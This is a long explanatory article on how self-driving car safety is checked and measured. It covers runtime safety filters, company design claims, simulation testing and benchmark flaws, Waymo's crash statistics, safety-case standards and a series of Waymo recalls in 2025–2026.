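To approve the lane change into a tight gap, the monitor would have to check how fast the car behind is approaching, as well as whether the space beside the car is empty. But the current design evaluates each certificate without using the previous one. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS conditions, which would bring back the four-second wait. They also assume that the driving software can produce a logical case for what it does. If the software is an end-to-end network that outputs only a trajectory, a developer would have to add a component that looks for the evidence afterwards.

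### What checking costs in progress and comfort

Few experiments measure how much a checker slows a car down or makes the ride less comfortable. The closest results come from research on filters that adjust commands instead of rejecting them.

Most such filters make the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe at that moment, but a small correction now can lead to a larger one a second later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections while keeping the original safety conditions. Across 100 collision-avoidance cases, the average amount of intervention fell by about half, so at least in that problem, much of the conventional filter's intervention was unnecessary for safety. However, smaller corrections don't necessarily make a trip faster or smoother, and the paper's mathematical bound doesn't guarantee an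 improvement in every case.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) studies a safety filter for learned adaptive cruise control and records safety, jerk, tracking error and the size of each correction. Running the learned controller and the filter together took about 2 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, so computing time needn't be an obstacle for a task this simple. The paper also reports that the emergency fallback could itself break the safety condition.

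In Pek's simulator study, people rated a cruise control with a safety checker at least as highly as one without, which suggests that a checker need not make the ride worse for passengers. But none of these experiments compares the same car with and without its checker over thousands of ordinary trips. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends that researchers report what triggers a safety filter, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a system rarely crashes because it drives well or because its filter keeps stopping it. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly argues that frequent unnecessary stops don't resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

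### How companies say they divide the work

Developers publish general descriptions of their systems but few details that outsiders could check. The following accounts are the companies' own.

Aurora calls its approach "Verifiable AI". In his June 2024 post, Urmson says the company encodes clear traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants, or conditions that must always hold. Elsewhere the system learns from expert drivers. The following month, Bagnell explained in *AI Alignment* (2024) how the rules and the learning fit together. The software proposes many manoeuvres, ranks them and repeats the process many times a second. It never proposes manoeuvres that the truck physically can't perform. More complicated rules apply during the ranking, including one that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing another.

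Bagnell argues that hard rules are most useful in rare situations, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate, where there may be no expert recordings to learn from. This is a good argument because it puts the written rules where learning is weakest, but it works only for rare situations that somebody has thought of. He also says that a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" needs a component that identifies the roadway. The red-light rule depends on perception in the same way. Neither post contains a proof, so "verifiable" here describes what the design should make possible.

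In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a system that combines learned and structured information. Its components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training, and Waymo can train the components together from end to end. The model also produces outputs that people can interpret, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says it uses these outputs to check correctness and safety while the car drives, and that a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory the learned model generates.

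The design tries to pass on rich information while keeping some of it checkable. Its weakness would be anything that appears only in the embeddings. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A checker that tested only for obstacles would approve driving past it. In Waymo's system, a vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route, so the response depends on a learned component. The company doesn't say what its validation layer checks or how often it rejects a trajectory.

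In an undated account, Mobileye separates the two jobs by the kind of evidence each allows. Perception has a right answer, because there either is or isn't a car ahead, so Mobileye measures how often its systems are wrong. It uses one system with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, and multiplies their separate chances of missing an object to get the chance that both miss it. If each misses one critical object in 10,000, both would miss one in 100 million, but only if their errors are independent. If the second system missed 1 percent of the objects that the first missed, both would miss one in a million, which is 100 times as many.

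Mobileye relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for driving decisions, where sensible people may disagree. It says it aims for zero failures, counting only accidents the car causes. It acknowledges that a car would be too slow to be useful if it allowed for a child on a fast electric bike behind every parked car.

Nvidia runs two complete systems side by side, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and an end-to-end stack with a model called Alpamayo. At the CES trade show in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said Alpamayo was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). TechInformed quotes him as saying that an evaluator chooses between the two and, when the system isn't very confident, switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

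The evaluator therefore has a large effect on safety, and its hardest case is a confident but wrong prediction by the learned driver. In the tight gap, Alpamayo might wrongly predict with high confidence that the other driver is yielding. The car would then merge unless the evaluator also compared the trajectory with a distance rule, and Nvidia's descriptions don't include this detail. The approvals Kani lists in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* cover cybersecurity processes, the operating system and complex electronics. They are useful, but "certified" here doesn't mean there are mathematical proofs about how the car drives. Kani's article concerns the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose version of the system still needs a supervising driver.

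### The case for and against end-to-end driving

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, argue that a single network should handle perception, planning and control. Tesla once used a separate module for each, according to Fortune (2025), while Wayve feeds raw sensor data into a network designed to cope with situations that written rules might not cover. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company has argued since 2017 for replacing the hand-engineered parts with one end-to-end network.

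Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the company's reasons for using end-to-end AI in a post on 25 October 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). His first reason is that human values are hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes one of his examples, in which a car must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. A strict rule against crossing the line would always send the car through the puddle, however deep. A learned system can weigh the two options, though it may also learn to cross the line when it shouldn't.

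His other main reason is that the boundary between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined", as quoted on the blog qwagrox. Suppose a perception module reports only objects that are at least 50 percent likely to exist, by its estimate. If it estimates a 45 percent chance that a dark shape at the roadside is a person, the planner receives an empty roadside and doesn't slow down. A network without this cut-off could slow down a little in response to the uncertainty. In the tight gap, an interface that reports only positions and speeds discards the flashed headlights. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also says that interfaces can discard information, and adds that they can deliver it late.

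The strongest reason to expect a more verifiable system to handle some rare scenes worse is that engineers choose what its interfaces carry before they have seen every scene. They are most likely to have left out something that matters in an unusual one. Some interfaces reduce this problem by carrying probabilities instead of a yes or no, or by carrying embeddings, as Waymo's does. A runtime checker is more restricted, because engineers can write and verify its rules only for quantities whose meaning they know.

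Urmson argues that pure end-to-end driving systems are hard to maintain. A network trained on human driving learns to roll through stop signs because people commonly do. The developer adds code that forces a full stop, then more code for the next bad habit, until there are too many patches to manage. He predicts that any system described as end-to-end either isn't or won't stay that way. Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, objects that when a black-box network makes a mistake, engineers have to retrain all of it and can't be sure they have fixed the cause. Torc's own trucks use learned modules with hand-written guardrails.

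Both companies, like Tesla and Wayve, sell the approach they recommend. Elluswamy partly concedes the point about debugging, saying modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. Even a planned set of hard rules can grow until nobody understands how the rules interact. The advantage of Aurora's approach is that engineers decide in advance where rules belong and can check each proposal against them in one place.

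The published record partly supports Urmson's prediction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that many systems now described as end-to-end keep structured information inside them, and some have safety filters. It now calls a system end-to-end if developers train its parts together for the final driving task, even if it has internal structure. By that definition, an end-to-end system can also have a checker, and Nvidia combines the two in its use of Alpamayo.

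Such a checker doesn't provide much formal assurance about the network itself, and most public papers on these systems offer none. The survey notes that mathematical methods can define safe limits for steering and braking but are difficult to extend to a network that responds to camera images and many other road users. It also describes a dilemma about where to put the checker. A checker that acts only on finished trajectories may prevent a crash without improving the planner. Including it in training can teach the planner to avoid rejections, but the combined system may be harder to certify. The survey excludes commercial systems that publish too little detail to compare, so it provides little evidence about what Tesla or Wayve may have verified privately.

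## Measuring how much of real driving the evidence covers

Proofs don't cover most of what a deployed car does, so developers support their safety claims with counts of miles driven, takeovers by test drivers, simulated scenarios passed, benchmark points and crashes. These measures are useful, but a developer can improve each of them without making the car drive any better. Each also covers only part of real driving, and usually covers rare situations worst.

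### Miles without an event

If an event happens at random at a constant rate of p per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without it is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if the event has not happened in n miles, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on its rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If a kind of event never occurred in those miles, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of about one per 57 million miles. A single event would weaken the bound to one per 36 million. American roads see slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so this method could not show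 that a fleet was safer than average even if it had no deaths in 170 million miles. Waymo's total had reached about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, which would give a bound of one per 90 million for an event that had still not occurred.

The bound applies only to the mix of roads and conditions in which the fleet drove. If 1 percent of the 170 million miles were on freeways, the bound for freeways would be one per 570,000 miles. A developer could lower the overall bound by driving more miles on the same quiet streets without learning anything more about freeways.

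### Takeovers and pass rates

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the automated driving system, or the system hands control back. California has required companies that test with safety drivers to report disengagements every year, and journalists have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. A company can raise its figure by testing in suburbs instead of city centres. It can also tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which makes the tests more dangerous. A company that seeks out heavy rain and roadworks will report more disengagements, although it may be learning faster.

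Scenario pass rates have a similar weakness. If a car passes 900 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, its developer can raise the pass rate from 90 to 99 percent by adding 9,000 easy variations, without fixing any of the 100 failures.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that even an honestly chosen set of scenarios can mislead in two ways. A test may be impossible to pass, for example when another car cuts in too close for any brakes to help, so failing it is not evidence against the software. Or a test may be so easy that a bad driving system passes. For example, if a car approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it through without slowing, a system that ignores traffic lights passes just as a careful one does.

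### Tests where the right choice depends on a few metres

Joseph Sifakis and colleagues developed a method that avoids tests the car cannot pass. They calculate situations in which the car can certainly stay safe, but only if it chooses correctly between waiting and going.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four public research systems in the CARLA simulator. One of them, InterFuser, has a top speed of 5 m/s. From a standstill at a yield sign, it needs about 4.8 seconds to cross a junction 20 metres wide. Another car approaching at 5 m/s covers 24 metres in that time. InterFuser can cross ahead of that car if it starts more than 24 metres away, and otherwise must wait. InterFuser also needs 2.3 metres to stop behind a stationary car beyond the junction.

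The tests vary both distances around these critical values. The approaching car runs on the same autopilot, so reckless traffic cannot explain a crash. Li and colleagues ran each test five times because the simulator can produce slightly different sensor data for the same scene.

When the other car started 5, 10 or 15 metres away, InterFuser entered the junction in every run. It then either shared the junction with the other car or, if the stationary car stood right at the exit, got stuck in the other car's path. When the other car started 30 metres away, InterFuser crossed safely whenever the exit was clear. In one merging test, five runs of the same case produced four different outcomes: InterFuser waited, merged safely, hit the other car, or was hit by it.

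Li and colleagues compared the results with those of four modular autopilots they had tested earlier: Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of two simulators.

| Situation | Four end-to-end autopilots | Four modular autopilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | all could wait or go safely, but two sometimes left the road | all could wait or go safely, and none left the road |
| Lane change | three stayed put even when the change was safe | one was too cautious |
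| Yield sign | none waited safely | three waited safely |
| Traffic light | one never went, two never waited, one failed throughout | three could wait or go safely |
| Failed a test but passed a harder one | all four | one |

Li and colleagues judge the overall failure rates comparable, though the end-to-end systems had extra problems. LMDrive, which uses a large language model, could not change lanes even on an empty road. It also turned right at junchtions where its route went straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement. These results don't carry over directly to commercial cars. The four systems have top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, and they note that further faults may not show up at such low speeds.

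The traffic-light tests show that a system can get good results while driving badly. The light turned yellow when the car was just close enough to get through, and InterFuser and MILE, another of the four systems, nearly always got through. But both also drive through lights that are already red. Li and colleagues found this only by looking beyond their own method, which focuses on difficult choices and can miss failures to follow simple rules.

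The last row of the table is a problem for measuring coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that most of eight open autopilots break assumptions such as that a car which behaves well at two distances also behaves well between them, or that a car which passes a hard test will pass an easier one. For a system this erratic, a grid of passed tests covers little more than the points on the grid. A proof over a whole range of distances would not need these assumptions.

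### Coverage of code

Another measure of testing is how much of the software it exercised. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to the planning software in version 7.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo sorts driving into 14 kinds of scene, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between these scenes in the code and combined 30 of them with 32 ways another vehicle might behave. An automatic search then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre, favouring variations that brought the Apollo-driven car closer to danger.

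A search of Apollo's behaviour in 20,635 tests found 520 hazardous behaviours, traced to 15 causes. Because the search targeted failures, the ratio of hazardous behaviours to tests, 2.5 percent, does not estimate how often Apollo fails on the road.

Some of the causes were small details. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart, which is half the width of each 3.5-metre lane plus a margin of 0.3 metres. On one simulated road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car could not move into the lane it needed, and it gave no warning. In another case, Apollo placed an imaginary wall at a stop sign and removed it only while the software was in its stop-sign scene. If the car recalculated its route just after its front had crossed the line, the software switched to lane following and the car stayed behind the wall permanently. In a third case,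 the car did not brake hard enough for a stationary vehicle because the software was smoothing the ride.

At least 407 of the 520 behaviours were not collisions. In these cases, the car got stuck, failed to reach its destination, or failed to complete an emergency stop. Crash statistics would have left out nearly all of them.

The tests ran 84 percent of the planner's functions and 63 percent of its decision branches. These figures help a developer find untested code, but 100 percent would not mean the tests covered all of driving. A planner with no code for temporary ramp closures, for example, could reach 100 percent without being tested on one. Kim and colleagues also used only one other vehicle at a time, always travelling in the same direction as the car.

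### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks reduce many tests to one score, which makes it easy to compare systems and to optimize them for that score. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of simulated driving, multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each incident. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8.

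A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly but stops halfway. The formula can also reward stopping early. A car that runs one red light in every tenth of the route scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8, if it finishes. If it parks after three tenths, it scores 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3, so a developer could more than triple the score by making the car stop there.

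On one of the four route sets that Li and colleagues used, MILE and LMDrive had nearly equal scores (19.3 and 19.5), though passengers would not consider them equally good drivers. MILE completed 91 percent of the distance with many incidents, while LMDrive completed 24 percent with few.

Transfuser came second on all four sets, but in ordinary traffic it caused 37 of the 79 accidents that were the tested autopilots' fault. The other three autopilots caused 14 each. The Leaderboard applied the same penalties regardless of fault, including for another 25 accidents that background vehicles caused and for cases in which a cyclist rode into the side of the car at 36 km/h.

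Rankings of driving software can also reverse with the kind of test. Many benchmarks replay a recorded drive, have the software propose a trajectory at each moment, and measure how close it comes to what the human driver did. The proposals never move the car, so an error doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the software steers it, and small errors can build up. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of test on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. A small network that received only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion matched human trajectories best but drove poorly in closed loop. The best closed-loop driver was a planner built on hand-written rules, although it matched human trajectories badly.

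The network matched the recorded driving well because a car usually continues its current motion. Training for the replay score would therefore reward software that responds little to the road. The closed-loop test is better, but it gave the planner a correct list of nearby objects, so it did not show how the winning rules would perform if the car misread a sign.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

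Crash rates are the measure closest to what people care about. Waymo reports that over its 270 million miles to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer). These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

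By these figures, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had about 58. If we account only for chance variation in Waymo's counts, the 95 percent intervals for the reduction are 79 to 84 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones. The human benchmark is also uncertain, so the true intervals are wider.

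Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and bases its human benchmark on crashes on surface streets in the areas where it operates. A peer-reviewed 2025 study applied this method to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study's main results were 85 percent fewer serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections.

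Waymo's researchers produced those comparisons, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, published one in July 2026, titled *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

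The hard part was deciding which crashes to count. People report only about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. The researchers removed duplicate reports, crashes in car parks and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met these criteria, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

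A count of 64 gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 59 to 75 percent fewer crashes, again allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. The judgement about which crashes are reportable matters almost as much as chance. Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found that 26.8 percent of crashes were or might be reportable. If that proportion held for Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would still be large, at about 60 percent instead of 68.

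The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting rather than worse driving. A company that expanded mainly in cities like Phoenix would improve its overall figure even if its cars drove no better in any city.

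#### Objections to the comparison

Jang found several ways the federal crash data can mislead. One is that many robotaxis are empty. In just over half of driverless crashes, nobody was in the car, so there were fewer people to injure. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving an automated car caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with somebody inside, their share rose to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the difference. Some of Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes may therefore come from cars being empty. This should affect the IIHS comparison of all police-reportable crashes less.

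Towing also complicates comparisons between automated and human crashes. A crash that ends with a tow usually counts as serious, but robotaxi companies also tow barely damaged cars that can't restart by themselves. If any tow counts, crashes while reversing seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. They drop out of the serious category if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

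Jang compares the kinds of crash that occur rather than how many, so the analysis doesn't need mileage. Among crashes severe enough to compare, turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers. Driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle from behind. The data set includes reports from every American operator, but Waymo accounts for most of the driverless crashes. The rear-end result came from structured fields in the reports, but the result for turns is less certain because it relied on a language model that identified the crash type correctly only 74 percent of the time.

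Other critics, such as Streetsblog, consider the average human driver far too low a standard, since that average includes people who are drunk or texting. Insurance data partly address this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of new cars with modern assistance systems. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This fairly limits what the figures cover, but it doesn't weaken them within those areas.

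Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than average drivers on the roads where they operate. Several independent methods show a lower crash rate, and none of the corrections comes close to removing the difference.

### A good average with a blind spot

The same car may still fail every time in some rare situation. Suppose a Waymo meets a certain kind of temporary sign once every 500,000 miles and always ignores it, and one such mistake in 100 injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would make about 540 of these mistakes and cause about five injury crashes. Fixing the fault would raise the company's reduction in injury crashes only from 82 percent to 82.5 percent, so nobody could detect the fault from the average.

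Waymo's crash record and the closed ramps in Phoenix are therefore consistent. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so they will all repeat a systematic fault, unlike a human driver's careless moment. When roadworks spread or a company enters a new city, a situation that came up once in 500,000 miles may become common, and the old average no longer applies.

Many mistakes cause no collision. The federal reports cover crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it may not appear in them.

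### Joining proof and statistics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives a developer somewhere to put a proof and a crash rate side by side, and to explain what each covers. The simplest way to combine them is to separate the hours in which the assumptions of the proof hold from the hours in which they don't. If q is the share of hours outside the assumptions, the total risk per hour is

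R = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out,

where r_in is the risk per hour inside the assumptions and r_out the risk outside them. The risk inside is not zero, because the proof may cover only planning, and a tyre can still burst.

Suppose the risk of a fatal crash is one in a billion per hour when the assumptions hold and one in ten thousand when they fail, and they fail for 0.1 percent of the car's driving hours. The overall risk is then about one in ten million per hour, a hundred times the risk when the assumptions hold. The table shows how the overall risk changes if the developer improves one of the three numbers by a factor of ten.

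| Improvement | Deaths per billion hours inside | Deaths per billion hours outside | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Risk inside is ten times lower | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk outside is ten times lower | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Car is outside ten times less often | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The inside and outside columns show how much each contributes to the total. With these values, a stronger proof about the conditions already covered would barely change the total. The developer would gain more by broadening the assumptions, keeping the car within them more reliably, or improving how the car performs when they fail. However, broader assumptions usually make the car more cautious.

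The most important numbers are also the hardest to measure. By the rule of three, showing that the risk outside the assumptions is below one in ten thousand per hour takes 30,000 hours of driving there without a fatal crash. If the car is outside them only 0.1 percent of the time, it must drive 30 million hours in total. At 30 mph that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo has driven. Track tests and simulation can supply hours outside the assumptions faster, if they resemble the real ones. The share q is uncertain too. A developer can estimate it from driving logs, but the logs won't include the times when the car failed to notice that an assumption had broken.

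### What standards and regulators ask for

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman, whose work on driving domains and micro-ODDs appears above, led the development of its first version. The standard requires a safety case, lists many hazards that the case must address or justify leaving out, and calls for independent assessment. It also requires developers to define safety indicators and keep monitoring them after launch, which would help reveal a wrong estimate of q. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require formal verification, so two developers can both follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

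Aurora published the structure of its safety case in 2021, and Waymo described how it builds one in 2023. Both documents show which claims the companies think they must support, but the test results, crash estimates and judgements behind those claims are mostly private. An outsider can therefore check the argument for gaps but cannot tell whether the evidence is good enough.

Regulators differ in what they demand before a car reaches the road. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for risk, and give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours. The car in the example above would roughly meet that figure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a goal of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than beating the average driver.

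The United States has no comparable federal approval. Since 2021 its regulator has required companies to report crashes, but as IIHS points out, they do not have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human was supervising. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

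## Finding and closing gaps after deployment

A fault that shows up once in half a million miles barely changes a fleet's crash rate, so a developer has to find it some other way. Waymo has learned of such faults from police citations, a school district's complaints, news reports and its own monitoring.

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall notice with NHTSA. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall usually means that it updates the software or limits where the cars drive, then describes the change in the notice. It filed at least five notices between December 2025 and November 2026:

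| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while a school bus was still signalling them to stop |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | entered freeway roadworks at speed |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes |
| Second notice of the same day | November 2026 | 4,488 | drove on before a police officer let them |

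The recall figures count every car with the affected software, not just the cars that made the mistake. They also overlap, because the same car can be counted in more than one recall. They add up to nearly 20,000, but the 4,488 cars in each November recall appear to be the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Cars that stopped and then drove on

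When an American school bus stops and flashes its red lights, other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights go off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to leave too early. In the case that prompted a federal investigation, according to NHTSA, a robotaxi stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the bus's extended stop arm.

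Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the road. These features had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. It appeared with a release dated 20 August that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

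This supports the warning from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that a software change can undermine the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but those miles could not have revealed a fault introduced in August. The fault was also rare. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations in the seven weeks to 14 November, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles.

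Waymo's engineers traced the cause of the behaviour in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event, every affected car had it. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal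 school bus passing* (2025).

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents happened after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

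Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The fault was present for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about fifty weeks followed. If the agency's incidents span that whole period, most of them could have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by four-fifths. None would have happened after it if the fix had stopped cars from passing buses altogether. Waymo's period without citations is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

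The second November recall concerns a similar mistake. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the notices in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The robotaxi recognised the officer's stop signal and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the space ahead cleared, the car drove on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the crossing traffic. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command once the officer was out of sight. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company finished updating the cars on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

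A formal rule can contain the same mistake. The earlier formula for obeying an officer, □(officer_signals_stop → stays_behind_line), requires the car to wait only while the signal lasts. Officers lower their arms, and a car that obeyed this formula could then pull out, even with perfect perception. The command has to stay in force until the officer cancels it:

□(officer_signals_stop → (stays_behind_line 𝒰 officer_signals_go)).

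This version would have kept the robotaxi waiting behind the line in May. But if the officer leaves in a patrol car, the robotaxi stays there indefinitely, so the developer also needs a rule for when a command expires.

### Driving into water the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather.

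The sensors worked in this case, and the fault was in the car's response. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many uncertain hazards. If a dark patch might be a pothole, halving the car's speed cuts the energy of any impact to a quarter. Slowing down helps much less in deep water, because the car still drives in and may stall or float. But stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk a rear-end collision, so the developer needs a way to estimate depth or a reason to avoid the road.

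On the same day, as an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the places and conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

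Waymo promised a permanent remedy in its notice but did not describe one. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended notice describing the remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

One of the six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix did so on 11 April, and the other five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better prepared its operations staff and cars for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks. One passenger in May told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

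In the notice published by NHTSA, Waymo says the possible causes are that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, that it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These need different fixes. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks won't apply a rule about them, however high the rule's priority. Better recognition won't help if the car already recognises the cones but drives between them to get away from a lorry. Waymo doesn't say how many of the 13 events had each cause.

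Correcting the priority is also difficult, because either fixed ranking can fail. If the rule against entering a closed lane always outranked avoiding hazards, a car whose lane was suddenly blocked would hit the obstacle rather than swerve through the cones into an empty lane. If avoiding hazards always ranks higher, the car may enter the roadworks merely to keep its distance from a slow lorry. As with the solid line beside a parked van, the developer has to split the rule, for instance by allowing the swerve only when a crash is otherwise certain and nobody is working in the closed lane.

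The first version of the notice, which NHTSA published on 17 June, contained only a general promise of software improvements. The July version describes updates that improve recognition, give construction zones more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down limits the damage when the other measures fail, because a car that enters a construction zone at 25 mph instead of 65 has about 15 percent of the kinetic energy.

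Waymo also made changes outside the car. It improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and every car capable of driving without a human had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closures, but three days later three cars drove into roadworks marked off with cones. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a three-car incident on Route 101 near Burlingame.

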